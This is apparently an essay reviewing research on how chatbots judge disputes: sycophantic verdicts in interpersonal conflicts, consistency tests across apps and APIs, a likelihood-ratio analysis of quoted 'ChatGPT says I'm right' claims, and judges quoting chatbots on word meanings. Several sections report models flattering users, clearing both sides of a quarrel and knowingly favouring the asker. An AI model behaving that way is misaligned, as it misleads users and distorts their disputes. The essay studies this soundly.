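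None of the experiments had a neutral comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval anyway. The experiments therefore compared only the effects of hearing "you were right" and "you were wrong", and some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been blaming themselves unfairly. More confidence would have been an improvement for them.

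Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not significantly change how much the reply affected their judgment of the conflict. The effects were stronger among participants who saw the adviser as more objective, and many described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". So a person who consults a sycophantic model before an argument may go into it more certain of being right, less inclined to apologise and convinced that a neutral party agrees with them.

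Participants also rated the affirming replies higher for quality and were more willing to come back for advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training and found that sycophancy mostly appeared before training on human preferences, the stage commonly blamed for it. After learning from example answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Nobody outside the companies can repeat this test on the large commercial models, because it requires the intermediate versions.

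### The same conflict from both sides

If a wife and a husband each describe the same quarrel to a chatbot, a consistent judge shouldn't tell both of them that the other is to blame. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models for this consistency, using a benchmark that Cheng and others had developed. They took 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been voted not at fault, each paired with a version told by the other party. Each model judged the two versions in separate conversations, answering only "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole". Klem and Peters counted how often a model answered "Not the Asshole" to both.

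They did this in the consumer apps that most people use and through each company's API, which lets software send text to a model directly. Consumer apps often add system prompts and other features that the API leaves out. An earlier review of 113 sycophancy studies found that 96% relied mainly on APIs.

| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
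| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

For the three American models, the app cleared both sides roughly twice as often as the API did, so published rates may understate how often this happens to ordinary users. Klem and Peters suggest that instructions to be warm and supportive may be responsible, but their design couldn't isolate the effect of any one feature of the apps. DeepSeek's app cleared both sides less often than its API did. They suggest that an emphasis on social harmony in Chinese culture may have made the app more consistent, but this is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's API being the least consistent of all.

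The rates date from May 2026, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model during the tests. The rates also don't separate sycophancy from the effect of one-sided accounts, because each narrator gives a different version of events. A model that accepted every account as true would clear both narrators of blame even if it weren't sycophantic.

### Hiding which party is asking

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) always showed the model both parties' accounts, so a missing account could not affect its answer. They wrote up 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, an inheritance or a roommate's dishes. For each one, they set out the facts, then used them to write a paragraph from each party's point of view. The prompt labelled one paragraph "my side" and the other "their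 side", and asked the model to choose between "You" and "Them". Swapping the labels and reversing the order of the paragraphs gave four versions of each dispute, or 240 prompts in total.

The labels mattered a great deal in tests of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. On average, calling a party "me" multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would side with that party by about 11,000. Models are often extremely confident about one-word answers, so even a change this large need not reverse the verdict. GPT-4.1 was biased against the user in a minority of disputes, while Qwen favoured the user in all 60.

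Telling the models to be fair worked badly. Qwen stayed heavily biased under every instruction. GPT-4.1 became less biased when told to ignore which party was the user, or to imagine that it didn't know, but a significant bias remained. When told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and began to favour the other party. Training can also overcorrect. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained to push back may criticise users who did nothing wrong.

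Hiding the asker's identity reduced the bias. Christian and Mazor gave a fresh copy of each model the same two paragraphs with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", so the copy couldn't tell which party was asking and couldn't favour them. They then passed its answer back to the original model, which still knew who was asking. The original mostly adopted the answer, and its bias fell well below the level reached with any instruction, but not to zero. GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, though that may be reading too much into a seven-point gap. An asker can avoid the issue by using the blind verdict directly.

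Anyone can do this without special software by pasting in two accounts under neutral names, but the second account is hard to get. In the study, the same researchers wrote both paragraphs from an agreed set of facts. People in a real quarrel would first have to produce something like a joint statement. An asker who writes both sides can easily make the opponent's weaker, even under neutral names.

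### What a favourable verdict is worth

Suppose someone says "ChatGPT says I'm right" and ChatGPT did say so. How much this should change the audience's view depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the verdict is if the person is right than if they are wrong. The audience multiplies its earlier odds that the person is right by this ratio. If those odds were even, a ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

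Let *s* be the probability that the model sides with the asker regardless of merit, and let *a* be the probability that it judges correctly the rest of the time. An asker who is right gets a favourable verdict with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*. One who is wrong gets it with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*), because the model then has to flatter them or make a mistake. So the likelihood ratio is

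[*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)].

With *a* = 0.8, it falls quickly as *s* rises:

| *s* | "You're right" if the asker is right | "You're right" if the asker is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Audience's belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% |
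| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 50% |

A one-sided account does much the same damage as a higher *s*, because it makes a favourable answer more likely whoever is right.

Klem and Peters' results give a rough idea of *s*. If a model has one verdict on each conflict and departs from it only to favor the asker, the rate at which it clears both sides equals *s*. For the ChatGPT app, *s* would be about 0.45 and the likelihood ratio would be 1.6. If the model instead makes separate mistakes about each account, some of the double clearances are ordinary errors, so *s* is nearer 0.39 and the ratio is 1.7. The same reasoning gives a ratio between 2.3 and 3.2 for the Gemini app. All these figures assume that *a* is 0.8, which is only an illustration.

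In this model, sycophancy makes verdicts *against* the asker rarer but does not weaken them as evidence. They occur with probability (1 − *s*)*a* if the asker is wrong and (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) if the asker is right, so *s* cancels out and the ratio is 4 in the opponent's favour. This does not hold for an AI that someone has pushed into being harsh, as happened to GPT-4.1 when it was told not to be sycophantic.

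### Quoting only the good answer

Now suppose that the model isn't sycophantic at all (*s* = 0, *a* = 0.8), but the citer may ask up to five times instead of once and shows only a favourable answer. A citer who is right will get a favourable answer unless all five are wrong, so they succeed with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997. A citer who is wrong succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.5, the same as for a single answer from a model that sides with the asker half the time regardless of merit. An audience that assumes it is seeing a first attempt will raise its confidence in the citer from 50% to 80%, when only 60% is warranted.

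The two problems compound. If *s* is 0.5 and the citer can try five times, even someone who is wrong gets a favourable answer 99% of the time. The ratio is then 1.01, so the screenshot is practically useless as evidence of who is right.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that once we know who is right, one answer doesn't help predict the next. Real answers are correlated. Klem and Peters ran their two-sided test three times in the consumer apps, using fresh conversations, and 91.4% of the results were the same all three times. If every attempt gave the same answer, asking again wouldn't help the citer, and the ratio would stay at 4. If the answers were identical for four disputes in five and independent for the rest, the ratio would be about 2.9, and selective quoting would do noticeably less harm than under full independence.

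However, that stability applies to repeating the same question. A citer who wants a different answer can reword the question, add a damaging detail, argue back or try another chatbot, all of which make the attempts less alike. Any number of such attempts could have preceded Musk's one-name screenshot of ChatGPT. Rewording can also steer the answer, which is worse than asking again and relying on chance.

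Disclosing every attempt would solve much of this problem. If the citer disclosed five independent answers, four favourable and one unfavourable, together they would give a likelihood ratio of 64, which is far stronger evidence than a single answer. If the answers are highly correlated, five that agree are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

### Couples who quote chatbots at each other

A psychotherapist quoted in bdnews24's *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026) had seen a sharp increase over six months in clients referring to AI when they discussed relationships. In CTV News's *Why you shouldn't turn to AI during a spousal argument* (2026), a Canadian psychologist said more people were turning to AI during arguments with their partners. These are impressions from people who see couples in difficulty, so we can't infer from them how common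 the practice is.

The most detailed accounts are in Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages* (Futurism, September 2025). In one recording, a woman driving with her wife and their young children describes her complaints to ChatGPT's voice mode and asks it to respond as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. ChatGPT answers aloud that most marriage therapists would likely consider her wife's behaviour unfair and emotionally harmful. The driver says "see?" while her wife asks her to keep her eyes on the road. ChatGPT has heard only the driver's version, in leading questions, and the therapists it cites are hypothetical.

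Another woman told Harrison Dupré that her husband answered a human counsellor's criticism with "ChatGPT says this", and never went back to counselling. A third received pages of ChatGPT text rebutting things she had said, and asked her husband to describe what he had learned in his own words so that they could discuss it. Several people said they felt "ganged up on", and the therapists in the bdnews24 report also describe a two-against-one dynamic. A wife whose husband was consulting AI wrote to The Irish Times that she felt "very judged by AI" (*It’s like my husband has got himself an AI therapist*, 2026).

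Readers of these stories, like the chatbot, mostly hear one side. Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who blamed chatbots for the end of a relationship. Nearly all were going through a divorce. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been bad and that the chatbot may have given good advice.

Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), an NPR story, offers a gentler example that includes both partners. A reporter recorded a tense conversation with her boyfriend, David, and gave ChatGPT the transcript. ChatGPT's answer was that she was doing most of the emotional labour. She asked for more balance and got much the same answer. David wanted to know why ChatGPT had credited her with "clear communication".

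Sycophancy may not be the whole explanation. Myra Cheng, the lead researcher on the sycophancy study, told the reporter that models also absorb the stereotype that women do the emotional work in relationships. If so, ChatGPT might have sided with the woman even if David had asked. The two could have tested this by having him submit the same transcript.

Later the reporter told ChatGPT not to cast blame, gave it a message from David and asked, "What's missing on my end?" After a good deal of flattery, it gave an answer that she found simple and accurate. She had phrased the question as if something was missing, so the reply would have been poor evidence for David to use against her. But she already knew that he had been making her dinner when she worked late and setting aside his own work to talk, and she could check the answer against that.

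## When judges quote chatbots on the meaning of words

The odds calculation for "ChatGPT says I'm right" assumes that somebody is right. In some disputes about words nobody is, because the word fits the case on one ordinary understanding and not on another, but a chatbot will usually answer anyway. Since 2024, judges on two American appeals courts have asked chatbots about word meanings or common knowledge and quoted the answers in their opinions. The judges also printed their questions, and colleagues sometimes replied in the same document, so these answers are easier to check than most chatbot judgments cited in disputes.

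### Why courts look for ordinary meaning

When a contract or statute doesn't define a word, American judges often ask what it would mean to an ordinary speaker. Textualist judges treat the word's ordinary meaning when the text was written as decisive unless the text is ambiguous. They argue that people need to be able to tell from the words what the law requires, and that binding judges to common usage leaves them less room for personal preferences. But judges have no agreed standard for how unclear a text must be to count as ambiguous, as Scher points out in *Beyond Words* (2025).

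Dictionaries are judges' usual source for the meaning of a disputed word. But they define words one at a time, and a judge can pick the definition that suits a preferred result, usually without explaining the choice. Researchers in corpus linguistics instead search large collections of real text and count which words appear near the disputed one. This can also mislead, because words with similar meanings, such as "pilot" and "driver", may appear near quite different words.

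Judges could also ask people what a word means. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested at a hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful method. Surveys are too slow and expensive to run for every disputed word, so a chatbot trained on a vast amount of ordinary writing seems like a cheap substitute. LawProse's *Judge Kevin Newsom's Arresting Candor in a Momentous Opinion* suggests that chatbots may make a better "person on the street" than any one person.

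### Is a trampoline landscaping?

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, dug a pit in a family's back garden, built retaining walls, and set a trampoline in the pit at ground level. A girl later hurt her face on the wooden surround, and her father sued. Snell's policy covered only landscaping, and his insurer refused to defend him because it said the work wasn't landscaping. The dispute led to the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024).

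Kevin Newsom, one of the three judges, started with dictionaries. One definition centred on altering the plant cover, and another on improving an area's appearance. Neither fitted his own sense of "landscaping". Garden paths seemed to count although they aren't plants, and so did regrading his own yard, which hadn't improved its appearance. Snell's work didn't look like landscaping to him in photographs, but he couldn't say why.

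Newsom then wondered aloud how ChatGPT would respond, and a law clerk asked it, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT's definition covered changes to the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, including paths, fences and water features. They next asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" The answer was yes, it could be considered part of landscaping.

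Google's Bard gave a similar definition but a different answer to the second question. Its answer included a table showing that the trampoline counted as landscaping under a broad definition but not under a narrow one, and concluded that there was "no right or wrong answer". Newsom summed up both models' answers as indicating that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". That is fair to both, but it obscures the fact that ChatGPT's answer took a side while Bard's denied that there was a correct side to take. A judge who had used only ChatGPT would not have seen this disagreement.

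The court did not need to define the word because Snell had stated on his insurance application that he did no construction of recreational equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. Newsom joined that ruling in full and wrote separately to propose that judges consider chatbots as one aid among several.

Newsom mainly argued that the models learn from hundreds of billions of words, from novels to comment threads, and so should reflect how people normally talk. He thought one of the most serious objections was that they invent facts, but he worried less about this for a general question about meaning than for a question with one specific answer. Another serious issue, he said, was that the training data may underrepresent people who write little online, though dictionaries may too. He also wanted a way to limit a query to a particular period, since a court may need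 to know what a word meant in 1787.

One objection is that a judge could try different models and prompts and quote only the answer that helps. Newsom replied that judges can already do this with dictionaries, and nobody thinks courts should stop using them. He had also published his questions and the full answers, which is more than judges usually disclose about how they chose a definition. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the existing practice is neutral. However, there are only so many dictionaries, and an opponent can check the same edition. Selective prompting is harder to detect because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and publishing the ones a judge quotes doesn't reveal the ones the judge discarded. Newsom also advised trying several prompts and models and reporting the range of results, which addresses this problem better if judges do it.

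He also came to regret his second question. He concluded that a chatbot is best used like a dictionary, to describe how people use a word, and that the judge should then apply the word to the facts.

### Did pointing a gun "physically restrain" a cashier?

Newsom followed his own advice a few months later in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Deleon* (2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a shop cashier across a counter, taken the money and left. The robbery lasted about a minute, and he apparently never touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a higher offence level if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Earlier rulings obliged the court to apply the increase, although all three judges thought those rulings had misread the text.

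Judge Robin Rosenbaum reached that view by looking up "restrain" and "physically" separately and combining the definitions. Newsom thought this worked well enough here, but pointed out that the method fails for phrases such as "white noise". He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined "physically restrained" as a phrase. A chatbot can define the phrase directly, which is an advantage over a dictionary.

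ChatGPT's and Claude's answers both matched Rosenbaum's reading. But when Newsom put the same question to Claude again, the wording changed, which alarmed him. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the identical question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The 30 answers differed in length and examples, but Newsom found a "common core": restraint requires tangible force, through either bodily contact or some device. He decided that the variation was a virtue, because if you asked millions of people in the street what the phrase meant, their answers would also vary around a common core.

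The comparison with a street survey is weak. A survey can show how many people understand a word differently, whereas differences between ten answers from one model partly reflect a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely next word. Scher makes this criticism of Newsom's experiment, drawing on work by the law professor Jonathan Choi. Thirty similar answers show that three models respond consistently to one wording, but not how many speakers would agree.

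The common core is also most useful in the easy cases. Everyone agreed that handcuffs physically restrain a person, but courts disagreed about threats. Rosenbaum counted at least five federal appeals courts that required more than pointing a gun and giving an order, and four besides her own that took a broader view. One of Claude's ten answers included blocking someone's path, which needs no contact, and some of the broader rulings involved robbers who did this. In the answer closest to the dispute, which a clerk got by running the question at zero temperature, restraint works through physical measures "rather than verbal commands or psychological tactics". That favours the narrower reading, although a judge would still have to decide whether pointing a gun is a physical measure or a psychological tactic.

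### A dog in a hot car

The D.C. Court of Appeals' *Ross v. United States* (2025) is the clearest case of judges using ChatGPT against each other, though it was about common knowledge rather than the meaning of a word. A trial judge had convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98°F (37°C) day, with the windows open a few inches. The prosecution hadn't proved how hot the car got or whether the dog suffered or would have suffered, so the appeal depended on whether common sense could fill those gaps.

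Judge Joshua Deahl thought it could. In his dissent, he described those conditions to ChatGPT and asked whether leaving a dog in them was harmful. ChatGPT answered that it was "very harmful". For comparison, he asked about an earlier case in which the court had reversed a conviction over a German shepherd left outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C). ChatGPT's answer amounted to "it depends". Deahl thought the contrast matched both the law and his own common sense.

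He argued only that a belief is somewhat more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. He did not treat ChatGPT as a measure of what everyone knows, since it had correctly told him that element 41 is niobium, which few people know. He also had three law clerks repeat the question about the car, and each got an answer beginning with "Yes".

The majority responded in a footnote by asking ChatGPT about the car in an earlier case, where the court had held that the evidence didn't prove a working ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated that such a car was worth $3,000 to $5,000. The majority argued that a confident answer from ChatGPT doesn't establish that the evidence meets the criminal standard of proof.

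Deahl then reworded the majority's question to ask whether ChatGPT would say "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the car was worth more than $1,000. It replied that this was likely but depended on things like mileage and condition. When he used the same phrase about the dog, it said yes. His wording was closer to the legal issue than the majority's, but it is hard to know how much weight to give the answers, because nothing in the exchange shows that ChatGPT applies that standard as a court would.

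Deahl's original question also left out two points that the majority relied on. The majority thought the car had been in the shade, and an animal control officer had testified that Cinnamon "looked fine" after the rescue. Deahl believed there had been very little shade and that the dog would have suffered if left longer, so the omissions made sense to him. But ChatGPT was still answering a question based on one side's view of the evidence, as it does when one spouse describes a quarrel.

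Judge John Howard, concurring, approved of both colleagues' use of the tool because they had used it to think through the problem and had not delegated the decision. He worried mostly about other uses, such as uploading briefs to a chatbot, which might expose confidential material or reveal who is on the panel before the court announces it.

### Testing the answers

Newsom kept his wording fixed and repeated the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, varied the wording instead, asking about each of 138 short insurance disputes in nine ways. One version ended "yes or no", another ended "no or yes", others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the loss was covered, and two offered lettered options. They put every version to 15 models and recorded which verdict each model rated as more probable.

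Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict for all nine wordings. Three models each gave the same answer to the basic yes-or-no question in every dispute, so their answers evidently did not depend on the facts.

The figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the strongest model look worse than it was. Some wordings, such as asking whether the model disagreed that a person was *not* covered, might confuse people too. Four of the nine wordings accounted for two-thirds of the minority verdicts. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes, which is reasonably stable for someone who asks in good faith. But in 133 disputes, at least one of the nine wordings reversed GPT-4's usual verdict, so someone who wanted a particular answer could have found a wording that produced it.

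Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who had judged the same disputes, about 30 per dispute. The best result came from GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered. With the most favourable cut-off, they predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage under a policy that covered escaping water, but only 17% of people thought the loss was covered.

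The researchers consider an error rate of one in six disqualifying because they want a tool that courts can rely on. Newsom claimed only that chatbots might help alongside other tools. Testing that claim would require knowing how often a judge with a dictionary correctly predicts what most people think, which the researchers didn't measure. They also asked models to apply a term to facts, the kind of question Newsom had come to regret asking. The models they tested are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

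Choi's work provides a human comparison. According to Scher, eight models answering the same questions about ordinary meaning had an agreement score of 0.051, close to zero, while 1,007 people scored 0.285. People agreed with each other considerably more than the models did, but far from completely. Some of these questions may have divided ordinary speakers.

Scher adapted Choi's method to real rulings. He chose eight cases from the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, in which the judges had said explicitly whether a text was ambiguous. He gave GPT-4 Turbo 100 paraphrases of each question and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). He then averaged the most likely numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and treated averages near the middle of the scale as a finding of ambiguity. By this measure, the model's answers matched the court's rulings on ambiguity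 in four of the eight cases.

Eight cases are too few to say much about the true rate. A model that agreed with the court 70% of the time would still match four or fewer out of eight about one time in five. The individual cases are more informative:

- **Security queues at Amazon:** the court found Oregon's phrase "authorized attendance" ambiguous, and so, on average, did the model. But its answers clustered around 0, 50 and 100, depending on the paraphrase. It got a middling average largely by being confident in opposite directions.
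- **Unpaid estate tax:** the court and the model both treated the text as clear, which counts as a match. They read it in opposite ways.
- **Selling crops:** the court found "farming activity" ambiguous and deferred to a federal agency, which said that the term included marketing the crops. The model was almost certain that it did, with an average of 98. This counts as a mismatch, although the model and the agency agreed on the meaning.

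The judges in Scher's comparison also had more information than the model. For an extradition treaty, the model was given little more than the phrase "charged with", but the court considered the rest of the treaty and similar agreements. Judges are also an imperfect benchmark for clarity. In three of the eight cases, at least one member of the panel disagreed with the majority about whether the text was ambiguous.

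Some researchers more favourable to the idea want to use the variation in a model's answers. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether objects such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard were vehicles. They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the replies with a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers. They argue that the distribution of replies is more useful than the single best one. If the distribution matched how people were divided, it would help a judge recognise a borderline case. Repeating one prompt would still not protect against a slanted question.

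### Stable answers may still measure the wrong thing

*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, argues that judges would still have a problem even if developers fixed all of this and a model gave the same answer however anyone asked. The paper distinguishes a reliability gap (whether the method gives consistent results) from an epistemic gap (whether it measures what it claims to). Its example is a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the sun's surface is. However large and careful the survey, it would measure their beliefs about the sun's temperature, not the temperature itself.

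Chatbots trained on ordinary usage may not report ordinary usage when asked what a word means. Purushothama and colleagues think it likely that they mostly imitate what people have written *about* language, in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums. If so, the chatbots may have been partly repeating dictionaries when they agreed with the dictionary method on "physically restrained", which makes that agreement less reassuring than Newsom thought. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues are similarly sceptical in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, though two of them also worked on the wording tests. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) add, in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, that private interests shape the models. Newsom had considered whether an AI company might tamper with its model to win a case. He thought it unlikely and suggested querying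 several companies' models as a safeguard.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also object to treating a persuasive answer as evidence of sound reasoning. Code is valuable if it works, however the programmer arrived at it. But people accept a judge's interpretation partly because the judge reasoned from the legal materials to the conclusion, and a chatbot can produce text that reads the same way without that reasoning behind it.

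Newsom's comparison with dictionaries applies here too. Courts relied on dictionaries for generations without asking for proof that they measured ordinary meaning, and few readers know how the editors chose or ordered the definitions. I think this is a better argument for testing dictionaries than for trusting chatbots, but it also means critics shouldn't hold chatbots to a standard that the alternatives have never met.

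### When a single answer is the problem

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, raise an objection that would apply even to more accurate models. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model supplies just one, bypassing the argument through which people would normally choose between them. The concept covers both words with separate meanings and words with one meaning but unclear boundaries. "Landscaping" is mostly of the second kind.

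Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", and it described a sled. In the American South and Midland, the word can also mean a stocking cap. Newsom concluded that users should supply context, but a judge who doesn't know the second meaning has no reason to mention the region.

People routinely settle ambiguous questions, and judges do so as part of their job. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say models are different because huge numbers of people consult the same few systems, users tend to treat polished replies as final, and the replies lack institutional safeguards such as an identifiable author and a way to appeal. They warn that users may never learn of the alternatives, that a model's value judgment may pass for a neutral fact, and that the power to settle public meanings may shift to the companies that build the models. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district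 used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that a new law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts".

The objection is weaker against a judge who quotes a chatbot in a signed opinion. Newsom signed his reasoning, the other judges could answer it, and he rejected applying a chatbot's definition mechanically. A court also has to decide coverage and can't leave it as a matter of opinion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and that this is a concern only when it causes one of the harms they describe.

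But ambiguity itself sometimes has legal consequences. In Snell's case, the Eleventh Circuit was prepared to assume that "landscaping" was ambiguous and to read it in his favour, and he lost only because of his application. In the crop insurance case, the court deferred to the agency because "farming activity" was ambiguous. If the agency had read the phrase more narrowly, a court that accepted the model's confident answer could have reached the opposite result. A judge therefore needs to know whether reasonable speakers would disagree about a meaning, as well as which meaning is most common. Bard declined to say whether installing the trampoline was landscaping, and that was arguably the most useful answer Newsom received.

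### Where the courts stand

A chatbot's answer did not decide any of these three appeals. Newsom's experiments appeared in concurrences, Deahl's appeared in a dissent, and the majority in the dog case used ChatGPT only to rebut Deahl. In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* was still examining whether courts can use language models to interpret policies, and said only that the models' definitions "may influence" them. *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025) opposes widespread adoption for now, but expects more judges to follow Newsom and recommends best practices for those who do.

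Scher argues that relying on a chatbot may also break existing rules of judicial ethics. Judges generally may not discuss a pending case with outsiders unless the parties can take part, and he thinks consulting a chatbot could count as such a discussion. Even if he is wrong, a party who first learns of the query from the published opinion has had no chance to suggest a different question.

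## What a quoted verdict does to those who hear it

We can't tell much from the court opinions about how much a chatbot's answer sways people, because the judges had their own reasons for voting as they did. Experiments can measure this by giving people the same verdict under different labels, or with and without reasons. But nearly all of them test advice from a source with nothing at stake, whereas people in a dispute usually hear the verdict from someone who wants to win.

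### Measuring how far people move

Psychologists who study advice often ask a participant for a number, show them somebody else's number, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person then covers:

weight of advice = (revised guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guesses 100, is advised 200 and revises to 140 has moved 40 out of a possible 100, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4. Ignoring the advice gives it a weight of 0, and adopting it outright gives it a weight of 1. Logg, Minson and Moore explain in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that a person who hears from one randomly chosen adviser should generally average the adviser's estimate with their own, for a weight of 0.5. In practice, people give human advice a weight of about 0.30 to 0.35.

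This measure works only with numbers, so it can't be used for a verdict such as "Elon Musk" or "yes, that is landscaping". For questions of opinion, researchers usually ask people how strongly they support something on a scale from 0 to 100, and measure how many points their answer moves.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people bet on either human forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and chose whether their own forecasts of students' success or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Some had first watched the model make 15 forecasts and seen how far off each one was. The model beat the humans in all five experiments, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had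 also seen it outperform them. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

Logg and colleagues found seemingly the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that an algorithm had calculated this from earlier participants' guesses, and others that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would revise to 152 or 149. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so both groups should have moved further.

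People also preferred algorithms when forecasting pop songs' chart positions and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The two papers conflict less than you would expect from their titles. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose a human. Later researchers cited the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, a claim that does not appear in it.

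*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and others, tried to explain the remaining disagreement across 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Otherwise they favoured humans, by 0.50. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they favour humans. On this account, people should accept an AI verdict more readily in an argument about the date of a photograph than in one about which spouse is being unfair.

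These averages may soon be out of date. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) argues that consumers' resistance to AI is changing fast and often reflects how researchers measured it. People who prefer human advisers may also still heed an AI's advice once they have read it.

### Fact-checks from a named chatbot

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues tested the kind of verdict that people request on X. They found that fact-checks by language models made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. For scale, Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%.

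Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Republicans are more likely to consult Grok, and its owner is a partisan figure, so people probably take the name as a sign of whose side the verdict is on. Someone trying to convince a member of the other party may do better citing a chatbot with fewer political associations. But even a distrusted source can have some effect. In the study Glauser describes, warning labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by more than 16% among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

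An older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), was less encouraging. A chatbot correctly identified 90% of false political headlines, but reading its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while reading fact-checks written by humans did. Part of the problem was that people became less inclined to believe true headlines that the chatbot had wrongly called false. Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023, which may explain why the newer result is better. But if people follow wrong verdicts as well as right ones, the benefit depends on how often the chatbot is right about the kind of claim in dispute.

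### What the label adds

If the label "an AI wrote this" carried authority by itself, a text should persuade more people with it than without it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest.

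Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance, and practically the same amount with the AI label as with no label. Older participants were the exception, and their support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human expert label.

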